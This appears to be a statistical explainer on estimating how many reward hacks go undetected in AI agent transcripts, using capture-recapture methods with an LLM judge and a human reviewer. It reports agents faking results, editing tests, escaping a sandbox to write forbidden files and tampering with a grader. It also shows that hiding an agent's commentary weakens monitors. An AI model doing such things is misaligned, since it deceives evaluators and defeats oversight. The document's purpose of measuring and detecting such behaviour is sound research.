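When the other detector flags nothing, n1 and the overlap m are both zero, and Chapman's estimate of the total equals the reviewer's count, which implies that the reviewer missed nothing. The variance formula contains the factor n1 − m, so the standard error is also zero and the normal interval has no width, even though the data contain no information about the reviewer's recall. Lincoln-Petersen is less misleading here because it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

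Zhang and colleagues' study of a food-ordering agent includes a real case of an empty list. The automated quality gate, which decides whether the agent passes, flagged none of the 100 test conversations in one batch. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, though these were quality defects, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order, and not reward hacks. Because the gate flags conversations and the reviewers counted defects, the two counts don't form a proper two-by-two table. If the reviewers had found 23 defective conversations, Chapman's formula would give a total of 23 with a standard error of zero. The log interval with 0.5 added to each count would run from 23 to more than 1,200, so the only useful upper limit would be the number of conversations in the batch, 100.

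Zhang and colleagues show that a different correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, fails on the same batch. It uses a detector's known error rates to adjust the share of items the detector flags. When that share is zero, the adjusted rate is zero or negative, whatever the error rates are. The gate caught none of the 23 defects the reviewers found, which gives a 95% interval for its recall of 0% to 14%. But dividing a count of zero by a low recall still can't produce a total.

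In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind this empty list wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. The gate failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the judge's quality scores. An evaluator could have treated the notes as flags, had someone adjudicate them, and compared the results with the reviewers' findings. When a detector returns nothing, it is worth checking which of its outputs were counted before concluding that it found no cases.

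The same study also provides two working detectors, people who separately labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 as defective, the other flagged 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. If every flag is correct, the two people found 16 defective conversations between them, and Chapman's estimate of the total is 16.8, which suggests they missed about one. The adjusted log interval still reaches 32, because only one conversation was on the shorter list alone. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the eight disagreements was not a missed defect. Removing that flag lowers the estimate to 15.7 if it was on the longer list, or 15.0 if it was on the shorter one.

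### How many cases does a precise estimate need?

The detectors' recalls and the number of true cases largely determine how precise the estimate will be, so an evaluator can predict the standard error before the search. For independent detectors with recalls p1 and p2, the expected overlap is again N·p1·p2, and the expected numbers found by only one detector are N·p1(1 − p2) and N·p2(1 − p1). Substituting these into the variance of the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and dividing by the total gives

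relative standard error ≈ √((1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (N × p1 × p2))

In the running example, where the recalls are about two thirds and one half and the total is about 90, the formula gives 7.5%. That is close to the 7.2% from the actual counts (6.4 / 89.5). The table shows the result for other recalls and totals.

| Recalls of the two detectors | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 400 | Expected overlap at N = 100 |
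|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 64 |
| 50% and 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25 |
| 80% and 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 16 |
| 30% and 30% | 47% | 23% | 12% | 9 |
| 20% and 20% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 4 |

The larger percentages are only rough, because the formula uses a normal approximation that works only when the overlap is large enough. At N = 25, if each detector has 20% recall, the expected overlap is 1, and no single percentage describes the uncertainty well.

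Krebs repeats three standard targets for an estimate's maximum error, to be met 95% of the time: 50% for a preliminary survey, 25% for managing a population and 10% for research. Dividing by 1.96 gives relative standard errors of about 26%, 13% and 5%. With the running example's recalls, meeting the 25% target requires about 31 true cases, and meeting the 10% target requires about 190. If 2% of transcripts contain reward hacking, both detectors have to search the same set of roughly 9,600 transcripts to cover 190 cases. With recalls of 20%, even the 25% target requires nearly 1,000 true cases, or about 49,000 transcripts.

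Better recall can therefore save a lot of reading. Raising both recalls from 20% to 50% cuts the relative standard error to a quarter, and getting the same gain by adding transcripts would take 16 times as many. Krebs also advises making the two samples about equal in size, which gives the most precision for a given number of captures. By the planning formula, this holds when the recalls add up to less than 100%. For 100 cases, two detectors at 30% recall give a relative standard error of 23%, while a pair at 50% and 10% gives 30%, although each pair produces 60 finds in total. When the recalls add up to exactly 100%, the split makes no difference, so the 50–50 and 80–20 rows of the table match.

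## What does a closed population mean for a fixed set of transcripts?

The estimate requires a closed population, meaning one with no births, deaths or migration (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2021, *Measuring the undercoverage of two data sources with a nearly perfect coverage*). A lake only approximates this, because fish hatch, die and swim away between the two catches.

Stored transcripts don't change in these ways, so a run that contains reward hacking when the judge reads it still contains it when the reviewer reads it a month later. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which considers the method for astronomy, points out that the members of the fixed population "can be anything". But storing transcripts closes the population only if both detectors search the same transcripts, in the same form and for the same behaviour.

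### When a case reaches only one detector

Suppose 90 transcripts contain reward hacking. As in the running example, the judge finds two thirds of the cases it reads and the reviewer finds half. The table gives the average counts when some of the 90 transcripts go to only one of the two detectors.

| Cases that each detector received | Judge finds | Reviewer finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
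| All 90 reached both | 60 | 45 | 30 | 90 |
| 18 reached only the reviewer | 48 | 45 | 24 | 90 |
| 9 reached only the judge, 9 only the reviewer | 54 | 40.5 | 24 | 91 |
| 30 reached only the judge, 30 only the reviewer | 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 |

In the second row, 20% of the cases never reach the judge, perhaps because someone added runs to the set after the judge had finished. The estimate is still 90 because the reviewer's list is a fair sample of all 90 cases. The judge found 24 of the 45 cases on that list, so its recall across all 90 is 53%. But its recall on the transcripts it read is 67%, and an evaluator who used the 53% to compare it with another judge would underrate it.

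If the same 20% is split evenly, as in the third row, the estimate is only about 1% too high. The error grows quickly as the shared part shrinks. If a share u of the cases reaches only the judge, v only the reviewer and w both, the average estimate is about

N × (1 + u × v / w)

In the bottom row each share is a third, and the estimate is a third too high. If the detectors have no transcripts in common, w is zero and there can be no overlap. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports this problem in a literature review. A second screening split the papers into three separate sets, so no record was read twice and the screening gave no measure of its recall.

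These calculations assume that the 18 cases withheld from the judge are as easy to find as the rest. If the reviewer found all 18, the reviewer's list would grow to 54 and the estimate to 108, but if the reviewer found none, they would shrink to 36 and 72.

Shortened transcripts can easily create such a difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether language models can locate reward hacks in the transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. Its median transcript has over a million characters and its longest has 3.8 million, so the software that feeds a judge may have to cut some of them. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 456 agent runs, and the first successful step of a hack came, at the median, 76% of the way through the run. A judge that read only the first three quarters would miss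 that step in about half of the successful hacks. If the reviewer reads complete transcripts, the lost cases reach only the reviewer. If both detectors read the shortened version, the lost cases reach neither and the estimate leaves them out.

*Estimating temporary emigration from capture-recapture data in the presence of latent identification* (2025) cites a 1999 result by Kendall on animals that temporarily leave the study area. If animals leave at random, closed-population estimates become less precise, but if an animal's absence depends on whether it was absent before, the estimates become biased. Likewise, if the judge fails to process a random 10% of transcripts, its recall falls and the estimate becomes less precise. If the longest transcripts fail to load for both detectors, both miss the same cases and the estimated total is too low.

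Whether deleting runs between the searches biases the estimate also depends on which runs are deleted. Suppose there are 90 cases, of which the judge finds 60. If someone then deletes a random third of the transcripts, and the reviewer finds half of the remaining cases, the reviewer finds 30, including 20 that the judge also found. The estimate is 60 × 30 / 20 = 90, the original total. If a developer instead deletes 20 of the judge's 60 confirmed cases because their scores are invalid, 70 cases remain. The reviewer finds half of them, or 35, including 20 that the judge also found. The estimate is then 60 × 35 / 20 = 105, which is too high both for the original 90 cases and for the 70 that remain, because the only cases deleted were ones the judge had found.

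An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by freezing the set before the first search and dropping from all three counts any transcript that one detector did not receive in full. In the second row of the table, this leaves counts of 48, 36 and 24 and an estimate of 72, the correct total for the transcripts that both detectors read. Checking that the contents match as well as the identifiers also helps, because if someone reruns a task and saves the new transcript under the old name, the detectors may flag different runs that look like one shared case.

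### When the definition changes between searches

Changing the definition of reward hacking changes the population even if the transcripts stay the same. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a comparison by Vachhani and colleagues in which one judge checked the same 100 clinical notes for hallucinations and measured a rate of 35.2% under one criterion and 9.1% under another.

Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks also define reward hacking differently, disagreeing about whether to include failed attempts, minor breaches of a rule, and honest solutions that follow an abandoned exploit. In one of their runs, an agent planning city districts for the game Civilization VI found an unprotected control program for its own sandbox and used it to put its answer in a folder it had no permission to write to. The grading system rejected the file, and the agent scored zero. Zheng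 and colleagues count this as a violation because their definition includes attempts. It is not reward hacking under the definition used here, which requires a high score.

If the evaluator narrows the definition of reward hacking after the judge has finished, adjudicators can apply the new definition to both lists and remove the cases that no longer qualify. If the evaluator broadens it, the judge needs to search again with the new definition, because it never looked for the added cases, just as it never received the 18 that reached only the reviewer.

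### What counts as one case?

If each transcript is counted at most once, matching is trivial and N cannot exceed T, the number of transcripts. For a set of 1,000 transcripts, the earlier interval of 19 to about 2,100, for two short lists with no overlap, should therefore stop at 1,000. Each transcript that adjudicators have found to be honest lowers this limit by one, so if they cleared 40, N can be at most 960.

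Some evaluators may want to count separate hacks within a run. In the corpus that Zheng and colleagues labelled, 314 runs contained 419 hacks, and 80 of those runs contained more than one. Counted this way, hacks can outnumber transcripts, and somebody has to decide where one hack ends and the next begins. Zheng and colleagues treated repeated attempts through the same channel as one hack and independent routes as separate hacks. Three annotators reviewed every record under the same rules.

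HackBench uses a still smaller unit, the individual command. Its 169 transcripts contain 1,312 commands labelled as part of a hack. The median transcript has one such command, but a single transcript has 383, which is 29% of the total. An estimate of the number of these commands would therefore depend heavily on a few transcripts in which the agent took many steps.

Command labels also don't settle whether two flags refer to the same act. In Li and colleagues' test, a language model reads a transcript with numbered commands and returns the numbers of those that carry out the hack. An agent might use command 140 to write a script that fabricates results and command 141 to run it. If the judge flags 140 and the reviewer 141, they have found the same hack, but their lists have no number in common.

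The test results suggest that such mismatches could be common. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 70% and an average recall of 73%. On average, about 30% of the commands it selected in a transcript were not among the reference labels, even though every transcript contained a hack. Some of those may have been neighbouring steps of the right hack, which exact matching would count as errors.

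A failed match lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. Suppose the running example's counts of 60, 45 and 30 refer to separate hacks, and the person comparing the lists fails to recognise 3 of the 30 shared ones. The overlap falls to 27 and the estimate rises from 90 to 100. The union also rises, from 75 to 78, because 3 hacks now count twice. With 6 failed matches, the estimate is 112.5. Matching different hacks by mistake has the opposite effect. Three such matches would raise the overlap to 33 and lower the estimate to about 82.

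Statistics Canada has the same difficulty with lists of people, which it may have to match on names and birth dates that contain errors. Dasylva and colleagues simulated two lists that each covered 95% of one million people. In one version, a rule requiring exact agreement on every detail linked only 92.6% of the true pairs (records of the same person), so a list appeared to cover 88% of the population instead of 95%. The missed links alone would raise the population estimate to about 1.08 million. A much looser rule found 97.1% of the true pairs, but only about a fifth of its links were correct.

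Dasylva and colleagues advise favouring recall over precision when matching lists for capture-recapture. Their method can tolerate the extra false links because it corrects for them using the number of links per record. With a few dozen hacks, it is simpler for someone to read each doubtful pair and calculate the total twice, once counting the doubtful pairs as matches and once as different hacks.

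Counting hacks or commands instead of transcripts also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow, because the variance formulas assume that each case is detected independently. A judge that detects one fabricated result in a transcript will probably detect the next 20 as well, so 383 commands in one run provide much less information than 383 hacks in different runs. For most purposes it is better to estimate the number of transcripts that contain hacks and report separately how many hacks were found in each confirmed transcript.

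### Reward hacks that the transcript does not show

Even with a closed set and perfect matching, N includes only the reward hacks that a transcript can reveal. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 runs involved reward hacking but 30 left no evidence in the transcript. The judge and the reviewer can find only the other 90. They might produce the same counts of 60, 45 and 30, and the estimate would again be 90 with the same standard error. A biologist whose nets never reach the deep water has the same problem with fish that stay there. (Hacks that are visible but that both detectors tend to overlook are a question of independence.)

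Zheng and colleagues tested how well a language model could judge runs from this limited evidence. They gave it the task description, the agent's transcript and the final result, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The sample had 40 runs with reward hacking and probably 40 without, judging from the reported percentages. The model judged each run three times, and they took the majority verdict. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. Average accuracy was 36%.

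The researchers conclude that the transcript alone doesn't carry enough information for reliable detection. The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the judge did worse than random guessing, which would be about 50% accurate on an evenly divided sample. Missing information could reduce a judge's accuracy to chance, but can't easily explain a score below that. The judge may have been applying a different definition, or the honest runs may have contained suspicious steps that had no effect. The 65% is therefore the miss rate of one judge on one difficult sample, and the share of hacks that no reader could find in the transcript may be much lower.

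Zheng and colleagues also explain that while a transcript shows what the agent tried to do, the grading program's code shows which attempts could change the score, and the record of the result shows whether one did. The configuration of the task and its environment shows what the agent could reach. BenchShield, their monitoring system, also records which files the grader received and where the score came from.

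In one robot-control task, the agent had to submit a program that generated movements. The program also rewrote the grader's description of the robot, making its parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent's own commands only edited the submission and a scratch file. The tampering happened later, when the grader ran the program. A careful reader could have found the plan in the transcript, which included the code, but would have needed records from the grader to confirm that it worked.

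With these additional records, BenchShield gave verdicts on 126 of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. Counting the other 18 runs as failures lowers the figure to 84%. The transcript-only test used a different sample, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't precisely measure how much the extra records help.

HackBench can't show how many hacks leave no trace, because all of its cases are visible in the transcript. Of these, 128 were made by inserting hacking commands into transcripts of honest runs, and the other 41 were found by a language model that screened real transcripts, with people checking the results. An evaluator who wants N to cover less visible hacks has to give both detectors the additional records. Giving them only to the adjudicators would help settle doubtful flags but would not reveal a hack that neither detector had flagged.

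### From the count in this set to the agent's usual rate

The estimate of 89.5 cases in the running example describes these 1,000 transcripts. Its standard error of 6.4 covers only the uncertainty about how many cases the detectors missed, so the standard error would be zero if both had found every case. The evaluator often wants to know the agent's rate of hacking in future runs, but the standard error leaves out how much the number of cases would vary from one set of 1,000 runs to another.

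If the 1,000 runs are a random sample of the agent's behaviour, the number of hacks in them varies by chance, with a variance of about T × r × (1 − r), where r is the hacking rate. When r is 8.95%, this variance is 81. Adding the detection variance of 41 gives about 122, so the standard error is about 11 hacks. The 95% interval for the rate widens from 7.7–10.2% to 6.8–11.1%. More than half of the variance comes from the sampling of runs, so even perfect detectors would leave a standard error of about 9 hacks.

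A third possibility is that the 1,000 transcripts come from a larger stored set. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* applies a finite-population correction in a similar case, multiplying the sampling variance by the share of records that nobody has read. If the evaluator picked the 1,000 transcripts at random from an archive of 2,000, the correction would halve the sampling variance from 81 to 40.5, and the total standard error would be about 9.

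Runs of the same task are often more alike than runs of different tasks, which increases the uncertainty further. Zheng and colleagues found that the conditions that made hacks possible were mostly properties of the task, such as files the agent should not have been able to edit. One of their tasks produced both an honest solution and one copied from leaked answers, so a loophole doesn't make every run dishonest. But ten runs of a task with a loophole provide less information about the agent than ten runs of different tasks.

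Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sampling variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If the 1,000 runs are 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks and ρ is 0.3 (an invented value), the multiplier is 3.7.

| What the estimate describes | Standard error, in cases per 1,000 runs | 95% interval for the rate |
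|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 transcripts | 6.4 | 7.7–10.2% |
| An archive of 2,000 from which they are a random sample | 9.0 | 7.2–10.7% |
| The agent's behaviour, if the runs are independent | 11.1 | 6.8–11.1% |
| The agent's behaviour on similar tasks, with 10 runs per task | 18.5 | 5.3–12.6% |

The last row applies if the evaluator wants a rate for new tasks of the same kind. For future runs of the same 100 tasks, the multiplier is unnecessary because the tasks are fixed. Real collections can be even more concentrated than this example. The 456 runs that Zheng and colleagues labelled came from 96 distinct tasks, and the 169 in HackBench came from 13.

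None of these standard errors accounts for the use of a set assembled for another purpose. In the corpus from Zheng and colleagues, 69% of the 456 runs contained reward hacking. This is not an estimate of how often agents hack, because the researchers selected the runs from more than 31,000 and people had deliberately elicited some of the exploits. HackBench includes only transcripts that contain a hack. The rate also depends on the instructions. Li and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so a rate estimated from runs without that prohibition would probably be too high for runs with it.

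## Are an LLM judge and a human reviewer independent?

A judge and a reviewer can fail to be independent in two ways. One detector's result may influence the other, for instance when the reviewer can see the judge's flags. Or the two may work separately and still find mostly the same cases, because some reward hacks are easy for anyone to spot. An evaluator can prevent the first problem by controlling what the reviewer sees, but some hacks will still be easier to detect than others.

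### When the reviewer sees the judge's flags

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test files. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Three kinds of automated detector then checked the results: LLM judges, extra tests that the agents never saw, and a check for changes to the test files. People reviewed 27 runs, which included every run that a detector had flagged and some that a judge had called heuristic (a partial solution that happens to pass). They spot-checked some of the others and assumed the rest were clean.

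This is an efficient way to remove false flags, and Gabor and colleagues correctly describe the resulting rate of reward hacking as a lower bound. But the human review can't serve as the second detector in a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose the automated detectors find 40 true cases and the reviewer confirms all of them. The reviewer's list then contains the same 40 cases, so n1, n2 and m are all 40. Lincoln-Petersen gives 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, and Chapman's formula gives 41 × 41 / 41 − 1 = 40. Both estimates would be 40, with a standard error of zero, whether the transcripts contained 50 reward hacks or 500.

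Adding a spot-check of the unflagged transcripts doesn't fix the estimate. In the running example, the judge finds 60 of the 90 true cases. If the reviewer confirms those 60 and then reads a random tenth of the unflagged transcripts, they will find about 3 of the 30 cases the judge missed, even if they recognise every hack they read. The judge has then found 60 cases, the reviewer 63, and both 60, so the formula gives a total of 63. The formula assumes that the reviewer was as likely to find a case the judge missed as one it found, but the reviewer never opened nine tenths of the unflagged transcripts.

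The same experiment does contain two detectors that each searched every run separately, the hidden tests and the judge. The hidden tests flagged 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The reviewers decided that 7 were reward hacks, 3 were heuristics, and 4 were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. An evaluator could measure a real overlap by comparing those 7 with the judge's confirmed cases, with the human reviewers as adjudicators for both lists.

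Influence can also be partial. In the running example, a reviewer who can't see the judge's list finds 45 of the 90 cases, including 30 of the 60 the judge found. The table shows what happens if the reviewer can see the list and it changes what they report.

| Effect of the judge's list on the reviewer | Reviewer finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 30 | 90 |
| Adds 15 of the judge's cases that they would have missed | 60 | 45 | 80 |
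| Adds all 30 of those cases | 75 | 60 | 75 |
| Leaves out 15 shared cases because the judge already has them | 30 | 15 | 120 |

In the third row, the estimate has fallen to the number of hacks that at least one detector caught, as if none were missed. In the last row, the estimate is too high, which could happen if a reviewer thinks their job is to find what the judge overlooked.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with lists of patients. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) examined estimates of the size of hard-to-reach groups, such as problem drug users, when one of the services supplying the lists refers people directly to another. They call these people "precaptured" because their second appearance is a consequence of the first. They found that standard methods can then be seriously biased. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income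 country* gives an example from deaths at work. If the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death, the physician who examines the body has probably heard about it too and will record it as work-related.

For transcripts, the referral might be a suspicion score in the viewing software, a colleague's message about a strange run, or a reading list sorted by the judge's verdicts. A sorted list can influence a reviewer who never sees a score, if they read the top more carefully than the bottom.

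### When both detectors find the same hacks easy

Suppose the judge and the reviewer never communicate, and a set of transcripts contains 100 reward hacks, 60 blatant and 40 subtle. Each detector finds 90% of the blatant hacks, but the judge finds only 20% of the subtle ones and the reviewer only 10%. The detectors are independent within each group. The table gives the expected counts.

| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
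|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge finds | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Reviewer finds | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Both find | 48.6 | 0.8 | 49.4 |
| Neither finds | 0.6 | 28.8 | 29.4 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 60 | 40 | 72.8 |

The combined estimate is 62 × 58 / 49.4, or about 73, when the true total is 100. It implies that about 2 cases escaped both detectors, when 29 did.

The error arises because the judge has higher recall on the reviewer's list than on the full set of hacks. It found 49.4 of the 58 cases on the list, or 85%, but only 62% of all the hacks. The list is easier because 93% of its cases are blatant hacks, compared with 60% of the full set.

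Estimating the groups separately gives 54 × 54 / 48.6 = 60 blatant hacks and 8 × 4 / 0.8 = 40 subtle ones, for the correct total of 100. But 0.8 is an expected overlap, and the observed overlap must be a whole number. About 45% of the time, the two detectors will have no subtle hacks in common, and Lincoln-Petersen then gives no estimate. With lists of 8 and 4, Chapman's formula gives 44 if the overlap is 0, 21.5 if it is 1 and 14 if it is 2. Its average is about 29, well below 40. Splitting the cases removes the bias caused by mixing the groups, but it leaves too little data to estimate the number of subtle hacks, which make up nearly all the missed cases.

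Separating subtle hacks from the rest also requires a label that doesn't depend on which detectors found them. If an evaluator defined a subtle hack as one that only one detector found, the overlap in the subtle group would be zero by definition. The label could instead be based on the type of exploit, the agent's model or the length of the transcript. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this approach for larger data sets. Its estimators allow the chance of capture to vary with recorded characteristics and assume that two of the lists are independent among cases with the same characteristics. If hacks of the same type by the same model differ in how well the agent disguised them, some dependence between the detectors will remain.

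GovAI raised the possibility that employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. If they do, OpenAI's monitor and its employees are an extreme case of the same mixture.

### Which way does the error go?

The direction depends on whether the cases that are easy for one detector are also easy for the other. Let each case have its own two detection probabilities, and let p̄1 and p̄2 be the averages for the judge and the reviewer. If the detectors don't influence each other, the chance that both find a given case is the product of its two probabilities. The average of those products is p̄1·p̄2 + C, where C is the covariance of the two probabilities across cases. It is positive if they tend to be high for the same cases. Putting the expected counts into Lincoln-Petersen gives

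N × p̄1·p̄2 / (p̄1·p̄2 + C)

The estimate is too low when C is positive, because the overlap is larger than independence would produce, and too high when C is negative. In the example with blatant and subtle hacks, p̄1·p̄2 is 0.62 × 0.58 = 0.36 and the average product is 0.494, so the estimate is 73% of the true value.

Differences between individuals make lists positively dependent if they affect both lists in the same direction. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* states this as a general rule, as statisticians often do, but the rule has two important exceptions.

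If the two detectors have opposite strengths, the estimate can be too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* gives an example in which one list tends to capture people from region A and the other tends to capture people from region B. For transcripts, suppose 50 hacks are in very long runs, where the judge finds 90% and a tired reviewer finds 30%, and another 50 depend on knowing how the grader works, where the percentages are reversed. Each detector finds 60 hacks, and if they are independent within each group, they share 27. The estimate is then 60 × 60 / 27, or about 133, which is a third higher than the true total of 100.

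The other exception is a detector that finds every kind of hack equally often. If the judge's recall is still 90% and 20% but the reviewer finds half of the blatant hacks and half of the subtle ones, then C is zero. The judge finds 62 hacks, the reviewer finds 50, and 31 are found by both, so the estimate is 62 × 50 / 31, which is exactly the true total of 100. Only one of the two detectors needs to find every kind equally often. A person skimming for suspicious behaviour is unlikely to do so, but one who reads a random sample of transcripts thoroughly enough to catch almost every hack in them comes close.

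Negative dependence does occur in real lists. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources of breast cancer cases: a tissue-analysis registry, a list of cases discussed at medical meetings and a screening programme. Pairing the registry with each of the other two sources gave estimates of 814 and 766 cases, but pairing the meetings with the screening programme gave 958. Among cases in the registry, the odds ratio between those two lists was 0.52, which means that a case on one list was less likely than usual to be on the other. Merging the two lists and comparing the result with the registry gave an estimate of 803.

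They could detect the problem only because they had a third source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of French health records, recommends at least three sources for this reason. It also describes the sources in the studies it covers as probably positively dependent, because the hospital doctors whose diagnoses go into one database are often responsible for reporting the same cases to the others.

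### How much would dependence change the total?

With only two detectors, the evaluator can still calculate what the total would be for different amounts of dependence. With θ for the odds ratio, the missing-cell formula becomes

neither = θ × (judge only × reviewer only) / both

Lincoln-Petersen sets θ to 1, which means the judge and the reviewer are independent. If θ is 2, the judge's odds of finding a case are twice as high for cases the reviewer found as for cases the reviewer missed, and the number of cases both missed is twice what independence implies. In the running example, 75 cases were found and independence implies 15 were missed, so the total is 75 + 15θ.

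| θ | Missed by both | Estimated total | Judge's recall | Combined recall | 95% interval if θ is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 73% | 91% | 77 to 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 90 | 67% | 83% | 81 to 111 |
| 2 | 30 | 105 | 57% | 71% | 89 to 143 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 | 40% | 50% | 111 to 237 |

The intervals use the log method with 0.5 added to each count. The last term of the variance is one divided by the number of missed cases, so it shrinks as θ grows. The usual interval, which assumes θ = 1, ends about where the interval for θ = 5 begins, so it will probably exclude the true total if θ is really 5.

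We can't tell from the three counts which row is right, because N, the two recalls and θ make four unknowns. For each θ, some values of the other three reproduce the counts of 30, 30 and 15 exactly. *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance* (Chen, 2020) shows this for two lists of deaths. The maximum likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the observed counts, is the same for every value of the dependence. The data are therefore equally consistent with any total at least as large as the union, and neither a clean-looking overlap nor a narrow interval is evidence of independence.

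Collecting more transcripts doesn't reduce the spread in the estimates that comes from not knowing θ. Ten times the data, with counts of 300, 300 and 150, would make each interval in the table much narrower in proportion to its total, but the estimates would still run from 825 at θ = 0.5 to 1,500 at θ = 5.

Chen measures dependence with a relative risk instead of an odds ratio, and the two are easy to confuse. The relative risk is the reviewer's recall on cases the judge found, divided by the reviewer's recall on cases the judge missed. If it is 2 in the running example, the reviewer finds 30 of the judge's 60 cases (50%) and 15 of the 60 that the judge missed (25%), for a total of 120 cases. That leaves 45 cases that neither detector found, three times the 15 that independence implies, so the odds ratio is 3.

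*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) uses the inverse of the odds ratio, ξ = 1/θ. It reports the estimate for a series of values of ξ, using two lists labelled ABA and HRW. ξ had to be about 0.51 (θ about 2) for the two-list estimate to be as large as the one from a different assumption about the dependence between lists. Two reasonable assumptions about the same records can therefore give estimates as far apart as those in two rows of the table.

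An evaluator can also turn a range for the odds ratio θ into a single interval for the true total. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) constructs an interval that should contain the true total with high probability if θ lies within the chosen range. A simple version takes the lowest and highest limits from the rows that seem plausible. If θ could be anywhere from 1 to 5, the interval for the running example is 81 to 237, compared with 81 to 111 if we assume independence. The wider interval still depends on the range for θ being right, and the evaluator has to get that range from evidence outside the two lists.

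An analyst can easily choose too small a range for θ. In the example with 60 blatant and 40 subtle hacks, θ is 49.4 × 29.4 / (12.6 × 8.6), or about 13, even though the detectors never communicated and were independent within each group. An analysis that allowed θ to go as high as 5 would estimate at most about 82 hacks, but the true total is 100.

### What do judges and people miss?

The best evidence about θ would come from having an LLM judge and a human reviewer separately search the same transcripts, with the number of reward hacks known in advance. The studies below don't do this, but they show what makes hacks hard to find and how often different models make the same mistakes.

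Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 reward hacks by agents working in a command-line terminal. They made two altered versions of each transcript. In one, they rewrote the agent's reasoning to remove any explicit mention of hacking. In the other, they kept only the agent's tool calls and their outputs. They had a judge, GPT-5.4, give every version a suspicion score, and compared the scores with those for 2,352 honest runs. The table shows how many hacks the judge caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs.

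| Version of the transcript | Hacks the judge caught |
|---|---|
| Original | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking removed from the reasoning | 62% |
| All commentary removed | 44% |

The agent's actions were the same in all three versions, so nearly half of the judge's detections at this threshold depended on what the agent wrote about its actions. A sentence in which the agent plans to fake an output helps a human reviewer as much as it helps the judge. Both detectors will therefore probably catch the runs where the agent was candid and miss more of the others, which would make them positively dependent.

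To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose that half of the hacks come with candid commentary and half with none, and that the reviewer has the same recall as the judge, 82% on the first half and 44% on the second. Both assumptions are invented, since no human reviewers took part in this experiment. The average recall is then 63%, the chance that both find a given hack is 43%, and the estimated total number of hacks is about 8% too low. The odds ratio is about 1.9. This calculation includes only the effect of the commentary and treats the hacks within each half as equally easy to find, so the real dependence could be stronger.

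Removing the mentions of hacking reduced detection most for hacks that resemble honest work, such as a trivially simple method that happens to pass the tests or a solution that follows the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. With all commentary removed, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were harder to detect than those by GPT-5.4. An evaluator could therefore group cases by exploit type and model.

There are two reasons to be careful with these percentages. First, Bercovich and colleagues got the hacks by telling agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task, and an agent told to do this may discuss its plan more openly than one that cheats unprompted. Second, an LLM judge supplied most of the labels, with manual spot-checks, so a hack that language models can't recognise would rarely have entered the collection. The judge's recall on all hacks is therefore probably lower than 82%.

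Detectors can also miss the same hacks because they lack the same information. Gabor and colleagues compared seven models as judges on runs by two coding agents. On about nine problems where the tests contradicted the task or rejected valid answers, six of the judges missed two hacks each and the seventh missed three. Many of them missed a hack on the same problem, where the agent had written incorrect code to match an incorrect test. None of the judges could see the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake. A reviewer with the same information would probably have missed it too, but one who could open the test file might have caught it. The whole comparison had only about a dozen confirmed hacks, so it illustrates the problem but is too small to estimate θ.

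Sometimes the judge has the evidence but fails to identify it as suspicious. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding benchmark in which some agents ran a command that lists a project's past and future changes. Because of a setup error, the list included the correct fix, which an agent could copy. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything about it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the known exploit, it identified the problem immediately.

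This was one action from one run, so it isn't enough to estimate recall, but it shows that a sentence in a judge's prompt can raise its recall on a type of hack from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The effect on the estimate depends on what the reviewer knows. If the reviewer has read about the exploit and the judge's prompt leaves it out, those hacks appear only on the reviewer's list, which lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. If the reviewer hasn't read about it and the prompt leaves it out, both miss nearly all of those hacks and the estimate is too low.

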